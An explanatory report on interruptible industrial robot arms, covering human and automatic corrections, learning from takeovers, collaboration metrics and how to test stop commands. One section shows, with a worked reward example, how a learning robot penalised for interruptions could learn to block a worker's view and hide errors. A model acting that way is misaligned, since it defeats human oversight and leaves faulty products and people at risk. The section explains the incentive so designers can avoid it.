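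The shares in the table will vary between robots and tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute 53% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures to physical execution, more than twice the share in Kwon and colleagues' study. Shen's team used a different VLA and simulator, and counted failed attempts instead of instructions.

### Corrections from people and from software

In the study by Kwon and colleagues, people wrote much better corrections than GPT-5 mini did. The model's corrections for the same failures, written in the same format, recovered none of them in up to ten attempts. GPT-5 mini is a small model and had only simple instructions, so this doesn't show that every model would fail. The co-authors wrote the human corrections themselves, so ordinary workers might not do as well.

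*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic corrections on a real robot arm. Its system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model instead of a VLA. The model writes a program that calls tools for recognising objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. If the program fails, a person says in ordinary language what should change, and the model rewrites the program. The program is an explicit procedure that software can inspect and edit, which a VLA lacks.

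The researchers allowed up to five rounds of correction for each task, then tested the final program ten times. In the automatic version, a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead of an expert.

| Task | Success with automatic corrections | Success with human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 80% | 80% |
| Put a block in a basket | 70% | 70% |
| Put a baseball in a bucket | 40% | 100% |
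| Put an apple and bread in a bowl | 0% | 80% |
| Take bread from a cluttered box | 0% | 70% |
| Close a drawer | 40% | 90% |
| Fold a cloth | 70% | 80% |
| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0% | 80% |

The average success rate over the eight tasks was 81% with human corrections and 38% with automatic ones. The rates did not differ on the two simplest tasks. People could spot that the gripper had released an object too high, which is hard to judge from images when the depth camera is wrong. They could also give advice based on experience, such as to close the gripper slowly so that the baseball wouldn't slip.

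ARCHITECT stores successful corrections for later tasks. In a study with six participants, people first corrected the robot as it stood a cup upright on a table, then had it stand a box upright on a shelf. With the stored corrections, average requests for help fell from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. When nobody could help with the second task, the robot succeeded for four of the six participants with their stored corrections and for none without them. The two participants for whom it still failed were among the three who had given only one correction.

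Automatic supervision has done better at choosing objects and tracking steps. In Shen and colleagues' system, a vision-language model checks the robot's progress about every eight seconds. If the robot has stalled or is handling the wrong object, the model rewords the instruction and, if that fails, can briefly take control of the arm. With GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, the success rate in 200 simulated kitchen scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%.

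But GPT-6 Astra often detected problems it could not solve. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at individual skills, 22 still failed after the system intervened. For now, it is sensible to let software check the target and the order of steps, and to rely on people to judge how far, how hard and when the arm should move.

### When an intervention spoils a good attempt

Shen and colleagues' system corrected 37 of the VLA's 85 failures, but 11 of the VLA's 115 successes became failures under supervision. Some of those 11 may be due to chance, because the same VLA can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

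Whether such a system helps depends on how good the robot already is. If b is the robot's success rate, r the fraction of successes that survive supervision and s the fraction of failures that it rescues, the new success rate is:

b × r + (1 − b) × s

Here correction preserved 90.4% of the successes (r) and fixed 43.5% of the failures (s), which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. With the same r and s, a robot that already succeeds 95% of the time would drop to 88%, because it has many more successes to lose than failures to fix.

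Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied the related problem of automatic alarms that predict when a VLA is about to fail. They saved a simulated robot's state throughout each attempt so they could return to the same moment and compare carrying on with intervening. They also calculated whether it is worth abandoning an attempt and resetting the task after an alarm.

The cost model counts one reset as equal to ten typical successful attempts. With one of the two VLAs, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.16 failures for every success. Each failure ran until the time limit, which counts as about 0.23 resets. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the start would save only 0.16 × 0.23, or about 0.036 resets per success. A false alarm would add about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again, so the detector would break even at a false-alarm rate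 of 0.036/1.24, or about 2.9%.

For both VLAs, the break-even rate for a perfect detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A real monitor that raised an alarm when the gripper stopped making progress had a false-alarm rate of about 7%. No monitor was clearly better than never intervening with either VLA, but one was better than never intervening with a deliberately weakened VLA that failed 34% of the time.

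When the alarm triggered a short recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra harm from false alarms fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. The routine froze the arm, released any object it was apparently holding and moved back. With one VLA, it gave the robot a realistic chance of success at some point in 33 of 66 failures, compared with 14 if the robot carried on. With a weakened version of that VLA, the routine lowered the number from 51 to 41 of 87. In joint assembly, the routine would also release the bracket, causing it to drop.

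People also intervene needlessly, as the Yale participants sometimes did with the competent robot. Such interruptions would waste a lot of time if each one caused a reset, but a push or a brief halt wastes much less. These calculations cover only time lost in a simulation, so they are no reason to hesitate when someone's hand is in danger.

### Learning from a takeover

If a person keeps making the same correction, the robot should learn from it. When someone takes control of the arm, the robot's motion just beforehand shows what went wrong, and the person's motion afterward shows what they wanted. The simplest approach is to train the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model further on the person's motions. But a motion that lifts a mug over a coffee machine in one place may be wrong for a machine in another.

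Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, extract a rule from the takeover instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A person takes over, corrects the motion and describes the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".
2. A vision-language model writes a rule with two main parts: when the rule applies, and a cost that rises as the robot departs from the desired behaviour.
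3. The software checks that the rule gives a higher cost to the motion before the takeover than to the person's motion. If not, the model revises the rule.
4. Later, when the rule applies and the cost passes a threshold, the VLA proposes several action chunks and the software chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The researchers tested this on three simulated and three real tasks, including setting a mug in a coffee machine, loading a coffee pod and shelving an item. In the real tasks, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages with only a few corrections per task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated mug task, it succeeded in 84% of trials after eight corrections. With further training on people's motions instead, it succeeded in 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this took the same number of corrections or three times as many.

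The rule's threshold depends on when the person stepped in. The software sets it from the lowest cost reached while the rule applied, just before the takeover, on the assumption that this cost prompted the person to act. The Yale participants waited longer before correcting an incompetent robot. If workers do the same, the threshold may be too high, and the robot will respond late to future errors. The rules also can't express contact force, so they wouldn't help an arm that presses the bracket too hard.

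BEE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from a reward. The VLA stays unchanged, and a small second model adjusts its proposed actions. A third model learns how people correct those proposals and how consistent those corrections are. The robot has to stay close to people's corrections for joints they move consistently, but has more freedom to find a better motion where the corrections vary. In the charger task, the spread of corrections differed by a factor of three across the arm's seven joints.

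Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with the VLA alone and with two earlier learning methods. DSRL doesn't let people intervene during learning, while RLT learns from their corrections without distinguishing consistent from inconsistent ones. The last two columns show the share of training during which people controlled the robot.

| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
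|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials. The charger and cloth figures cover only the delicate final phase, so they don't show how often the robot would complete the whole job. Every real task began with about 20 recorded episodes of human corrections, followed by 70 practice episodes. RLT reached 97% on the charger, but needed about three times as much practice. Even with BEE, people controlled the robot for almost two-thirds of the practice time in the cloth task.

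### Whether a robot could learn to avoid interruptions

Zhao and colleagues note that some learning methods use interventions as information about reward. In theory, a robot that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it can lose less by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder for people to notice or stop.

Suppose a correctly completed task earns 1 point and each interruption deducts 0.5. If the arm works in full view, the worker interrupts 30% of attempts and corrects every error, so the average score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the arm blocks the worker's view, the worker interrupts 5% of attempts, but 10% of all attempts end with a faulty assembly, so the average score is 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.875. The learner will therefore learn to block the view, even without any concept of a person or a stop button, although this produces more faulty pumps.

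Without the penalty, the scores would be 1 and 0.90, and the learner would prefer to work in full view. But removing an explicit penalty may not be enough. If every "stop" cancels the task, the robot loses the reward for completing it, which has the same effect as a penalty. Many learning methods also shrink a reward for each step that passes before it arrives. At 1% per step, a halt of 100 steps would cut the final reward by 63%. A designer can avoid both problems by letting the robot finish after a halt and not counting the halted steps when shrinking the reward.

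BEE estimates an action's value from the reward that follows and what the robot's own policy could achieve afterwards, so a takeover at the next step doesn't lower the estimate just because the robot has lost control. A method that learns from whatever happens next, including the takeover, can come to assign a low value to situations just because people intervene in them.

BEE's reward depends on the task and doesn't penalize interventions, and its results show no sign that the robot learned to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues switched off human intervention for the final tests, so hiding errors from a person could not have raised the success rates. But neither they nor Bahety and colleagues set out to test whether a robot would learn to avoid interruption. If one did, a safety-rated stop would still work, provided someone noticed the danger in time to use it.

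## What studies show about safety and performance, and how to test a system

The experiments below give some evidence about whether building halts, corrections and restarts into a robot's work makes the job faster, but much less about whether it makes the job safer. A company considering these features therefore also has to test the system at the workstation.

### The usual measures

Researchers commonly use these measures to judge how well a person and a robot work together:

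| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Human idle time | The share of the job in which the person isn't working |
| Robot idle time | The share of the job in which the robot isn't working |
| Concurrent activity | The share of the job in which both are working |
| Functional delay | The pause between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next |
| Cycle time | The time needed to complete one product |
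| Workload | How demanding people find the job, often from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance |
| Perceived safety | How safe people say they feel |

Suppose the pump takes 100 seconds to assemble. The worker is busy for 70 seconds and the arm for 60, including 35 seconds when both are working. Human idle time is 0.30, robot idle time is 0.40 and concurrent activity is 0.35. Neither is working for the remaining 5 seconds.

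People seem to dislike waiting for a robot. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot. Participants found the work more fluent and engaging when they worked at the same time as the robot than when they took turns with it, mainly because they spent less time idle.

Idle time can be misleading when people interrupt the robot, because a halted arm counts as idle. If an arm is idle for 30 seconds of a 150-second job, its idle time is 0.20 of the total. A 30-second halt to swap a wrong bracket raises that to 0.33 and makes the job 20% longer. The halt is still worthwhile if it saves the worker two minutes of unbolting the bracket later. Time per correct product, including repairs, is therefore a better measure than idle time or the length of a single cycle.

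The editorial *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* separates workers' perceptions of safety from their behaviour and from mechanical hazards such as crushing. The systematic review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* warns that very high trust or very low anxiety can lead to unwanted behaviour. For example, a worker who feels completely safe may reach into the robot arm's path without looking.

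### Commands compared with fixed routines

Angleraud and colleagues measured how smoothly a person and a robot arm exchanged bolts and tools while working on a diesel engine. In some runs, the person ordered each action by speech or from an on-screen menu. In others, the arm followed a fixed protocol, either taking strict turns with the person or carrying out each of its actions as soon as it could.

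| How the arm worked | Human idle time | Robot idle time | Concurrent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict turns | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Fast preset cycle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Commands by speech or screen | Almost a third or less | Almost a third or less | Almost half |

The 0.23 is calculated from the two idle times, assuming that the person and the arm were never idle together. It presumably comes from the hand-overs, which need both partners even when they take turns.

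Commanded work came close to the fast cycle and let the person decide what the arm should do next, but the measurements are too coarse to show which was faster. The researchers analysed the videos in 15-second steps, and a commanded run lasted about two and a half minutes, or ten steps, so counting one step as idle instead of active would change a score by 0.10. A pause of a few seconds would not show up, which may be why they found no functional delay in any routine.

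The timing may also have been too coarse to show a difference between speech and the screen. The researchers write that commands take longer to give on the screen, but the two methods scored about the same.

Each experiment was repeated five times, and a study with users was left for later, so it is unclear how well other workers would do. The experiments also did not test interruption, because a command given to a busy arm had to wait until the arm was free.

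### Rejecting a faulty part

An experiment based on a television factory came closer to testing a correction. In *Egocentric Gesture Recognition Using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for the Spatiotemporal Adaptation* (Papanagiotou, Senteri and Manitsaris, 2021), a small robot arm handed electronic cards to an operator, who checked each card before screwing it onto a television panel. If a card was faulty, the operator told the arm to fetch another.

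Fourteen people tried five versions of the system. In the simplest, they pushed a force sensor above the gripper, sideways to reject a card and vertically to accept it. In another, a camera on the operator's head recognised gestures and working movements such as screwing. The other three versions also tracked the operator's hand to decide where to deliver the card.

Each person used every version twice. The first time, the researchers made the first card of each type faulty. The second time, all the cards worked.

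With faulty cards, the job took about 20% less time with gestures than with touch. With working cards, the versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). The choice of channel may therefore matter most when something goes wrong. However, operators always did the faulty-card run of each version first, when they had the least practice with that version. The researchers also do not report varying the order of the five versions, so practice may have improved the results for versions people tried later.

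Gestures made the job faster than touch did, even though the arm responded to them more slowly. The arm started moving an average of 2.01 seconds after the operator began a gesture, compared with 1.63 seconds for touch. Operators had to interrupt their work to push the touch sensor, whereas the camera could recognise their progress from the work itself.

A channel that speeds up the job can be a poor choice for stopping the arm. With a delay of 2.01 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 50 centimetres before it begins to brake.

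To guard against recognition errors, the software had to recognise the same gesture in 20 consecutive images, and the arm then accepted it only if it was expected at that point in the job. The second check makes accidental commands less likely but would also block an unplanned interruption. None of the six command gestures meant "stop", and the system had a planned response to a rejected card. The time saving is therefore evidence about corrections that a designer has planned for.

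### Waiting for a signal or predicting the next step

A robot can also save time by predicting when the person will be ready. Sayfeld, Peretz and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks*, tested this with 80 engineering students who built Lego towers. An arm delivered the large bricks, and the student placed small ones around them. Each student worked with three versions of the control software, in random order:

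- The timed version delivered a brick every 70 seconds.
- The sensor version started a delivery when the student picked up the 13th small brick.
- The adaptive version predicted when the student would finish, using the average person's pace, the student's own pace and the time taken for the last three pieces.

Students finished 7% faster with the adaptive version than with the sensor version, and 14% faster than with the timed one. The job took 317 seconds on average, so the 7% difference is about 22 seconds. The combined idle time of the person and the arm was 60% lower than with the sensor version and 39% lower than with the timed one.

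Less idle time doesn't always mean faster work. The timed version had 35% less idle time than the sensor version but was no faster.

Sayfeld and colleagues contrast their adaptive robot with current practice, which they describe as "Stop & Go" systems where the person and the robot work one after the other. None of the three versions let the student stop the arm. In a real installation, the worker would need a way to stop an adaptive arm, because a wrong prediction could bring it to the bench while their hands are still in the way.

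### Work with and without interruptions

Only one of the experiments described here directly compares a robot that can be interrupted with one that can't. In *Timing in Multimodal Turn-Taking Interactions*, Chao and Thomaz had 16 people solve a puzzle with Simon, a humanoid robot. The puzzle was to move a stack of five cups from one peg to another, one cup at a time and in a permitted order.

For half of the participants, Simon completed every reach and every sentence it started. For the other half, it stopped reaching and backed away when a depth camera detected the person's hand approaching the same peg. It also stopped talking if the person acted before it finished a request.

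Pairs with the interruptible robot took an average of 3.43 minutes, 25% less than the 4.56 minutes for the others. They also reported fewer awkward moments. But with only eight people in each group, the difference in time could be due to chance. The paper reports it as just significant, but a standard two-sided test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.08.

The task seems to have gone faster because people did more of the work. They spent 16.2% of the time moving cups when the robot gave way, compared with 10.8% when it didn't, and they moved faster than the robot. Chao and Thomaz also ran 200 simulations in which the person's behaviour did not depend on whether the robot gave way. In these runs, interruptions made no significant difference to the average time. The researchers say giving way might slow the job down if the arm is faster than the worker.

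The result applies only indirectly to spoken or manual commands, because Simon reacted to a hand that its camera was tracking. Nobody had to notice an error, choose a command or tell the robot to continue.

Robots can interrupt people too, for instance to ask for information. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) found that these interruptions only slightly reduced people's performance on a secondary task, but people rated the interrupting robot as significantly less helpful. A test of confirmation questions should therefore record workers' opinions as well as the time lost.

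### More information and more control

San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, examined what happens when a person has to approve each of the robot's movements. Their 24 participants built small structures from blocks, some of which were on the robot's side of the table. A headset tracked each person's gaze, and when they looked at a block on that side for long enough, the robot's arm pushed a block of that kind towards them.

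Each participant tried three versions. The first only played a sound when the system had identified a block. The second also displayed the block's name and picture. The third added a request to accept or reject the choice, and the arm stayed still until the person had looked at "accept" for two seconds.

| Version | Blocks placed | Understanding of the situation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 9.0 | 5.3 |
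| Sound and picture | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Sound, picture and approval | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The picture helped people understand what the robot was about to do. Adding approval did not improve their understanding further, and it raised the average time between block placements from 11.4 to 16.05 seconds.

The approval step seems to explain only part of the slower pace that the researchers attribute to it. The time between identifying a block and placing it rose by 1.77 seconds, out of a total increase of 4.65 seconds. The rest of the delay came before the system had identified the next block, when there was nothing to approve.

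Ten of the 24 participants thought approval was unnecessary for this task, but 18 valued the extra control as a safety measure, especially for dangerous work. One said, "Although you go slow, you feel more safe". These are opinions about a danger that participants did not face, since the arm moved at about 0.25 m/s, the researchers had removed sharp objects, and an observer held a wireless emergency stop.

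A worker who approves the right block and then puts a hand in the way still needs a stop.

None of the experiments by Angleraud, Papanagiotou, Sayfeld, Chao or San Martin and their colleagues used contacts or near misses as an outcome. The earlier experiments on touch commands and sanding did not either. The evidence that interruptible robots are safer is therefore indirect, such as how quickly a command takes effect and how safe people feel.

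### Testing a system with deliberate faults

A buyer can test whether a particular system responds correctly by creating faults on purpose. Testing starts with the safety-rated functions, because they protect everyone during the remaining tests. The first trials of the other commands should run the arm slowly and use a dummy hand, with a second person at the emergency stop.

For the pump job, the tests could include these faults:

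| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Put a long bracket in the short bracket's place | Reject it, or halt and swap it when the worker says so |
| Say "the bracket" when the tray holds both kinds | Ask which one |
| Pull the bracket out of the gripper | Halt and report that it is missing |
| Slide the pump 3 centimetres during a halt | Detect the change after "continue", and show the new movement before making it |
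| Halt the arm with two of three bolts fitted, then say "continue" | Keep holding the bracket |
| Play a recorded conversation that includes the word "continue" | Stay halted |
| Unplug the microphone or cover the camera | Warn the worker that the spoken or gesture stop isn't working |

The tester should also give every command at the start, middle and end of every step. The pump job has four steps, which makes 12 moments for each of the five commands, or 60 combinations. Some combinations that look pointless can reveal faults. For example, "continue" should have no effect on an arm that is already moving. If the worker says "yes" when the robot hasn't asked anything, the software should not save the answer for its next question.

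Four results need recording:

- **Delay:** the time from the start of the command until the arm is still. A video that shows both the person and the arm is enough to measure it. The slowest stops matter more than the average, because they determine how much space the worker needs.
- **Missed stops:** the number of stop commands that had no effect, out of all those given.
- **False stops:** the number of times the arm stopped without a command or a danger, per hour of normal work.
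- **Correct resumptions:** the share of halts after which the arm waited for "continue", then resumed the right step with the right part and did not skip or repeat any work.

Testers should run these trials with the workshop's usual noise and lighting, and with people whose voices or gestures were not in the software's training data. In the television study, the gesture software was 99.8% accurate with people whose recordings had been used in training, but only 84.7% accurate with new people. It never correctly recognised new people's gestures for starting the job or accepting the first type of card. A single average for all commands could similarly hide a "stop" command that never works. Additional training data fixed the two failed gestures and raised overall accuracy to as much as 98.5%.

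### How many stops are enough

Suppose the testers give 300 stop commands and the system misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system misses none of 300 test stops, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A system that misses one stop in a hundred on average would still pass this test about 5% of the time. If the system misses one of the 300 stops, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

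At one trial a minute, 300 stops take five hours. Lowering the limit on the miss rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 stops without a miss, or 50 hours, and would still fall far short of what a safety rating requires.

The 1% also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If testers divide the 300 stops equally among the 12 moments in the pump job, each moment gets 25. Even with no misses in those 25 stops, the miss rate at that moment could still be about 11%. The most dangerous moments, such as when the arm is pressing the bracket against the housing, should get more stops than the others.

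Repeating the command with the same few people has a similar weakness. If ten workers each say "stop" 30 times, the test includes 300 commands but only ten voices. Even if the software recognises every command, it could still fail regularly for up to about a quarter of the workforce. It is better to test more people with fewer repetitions each.

The same rule applies to false stops, with hours in place of trials. If none occur in 40 hours of normal work, the true rate could still be 3/40 per hour, or about one every 13 hours.

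The rule also shows why we can learn little about accidents from small experiments. Each of San Martin and colleagues' participants needed at least three blocks from the robot in each of the three versions, for a total of at least 216 deliveries. If the researchers had counted contacts and found none, the true rate could still have been 1.4% per delivery. At that rate, an arm that makes 500 deliveries in a shift would touch someone about seven times.

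### Testing the people as well

Scripted commands test the machine, but they don't show whether a worker would notice a fault in time. In the next stage, workers do the real job while testers occasionally introduce a harmless fault, such as the wrong bracket. Workers should know that faults may occur, but not when. Testers can record how many faults each worker misses and how long the worker takes to respond to the others.

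The faults should be rare, because someone who expects a wrong bracket in every other pump will watch the tray much more closely than someone who sees one a month. In the television study, the first card of each type was faulty in every first run, so operators could have learned to expect the fault. Surprise faults should never involve unexpected movement near a person's hands.

To find out whether the commands are worth having, the company can compare work with and without them, keeping the safety-rated functions active in both versions. Half of the workers should start with each version, so that practice doesn't favour either, and the main measure should be the number of correct pumps per hour. Testers should also record every contact and near miss, though a short trial will probably have too few to compare.

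A change to the speech software, the learned model, the gripper or the workstation layout can alter any of these results. The company should repeat at least the stop and restart tests after each change.

### Training and drills

Workers need to know what each command does to the arm, the gripper and the task. They should see for themselves whether the gripper drops its part when someone presses the emergency stop. They should also learn when a job requires lockout rather than just a halt.

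Knowing the commands is not enough if the worker can't use them under pressure. Drills should therefore start from the positions people actually work in, for example with both hands on the bracket and a drill running nearby. The most important ones are:

- **Immediate danger:** the worker goes straight for the emergency stop.
- **A stop that fails:** the trainer secretly switches off the spoken stop while the arm moves slowly at a safe distance. The worker says "stop", and the trainer times how long they take to press the button.
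- **A trapped hand:** one worker frees a dummy hand from the arm with the power off. People who work alone need a way to do this with one hand or to call for help.
- **Restarting:** the worker checks the gripper, the parts and everyone's position before pressing "continue", and leaves the arm halted if a colleague called the halt.

The failed-stop drill is the best way to check whether people rely too much on voice commands. If many of them repeat "stop" instead of reaching for the button, they need more practice or the button needs to be closer.

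New workers should also test the speech or gesture software before they rely on it. In the television study, adding three sets of recordings from a new operator raised accuracy from about 96% to as much as 99.8%. If the software still misses someone's commands after such an adjustment, that person needs another way to give commands.
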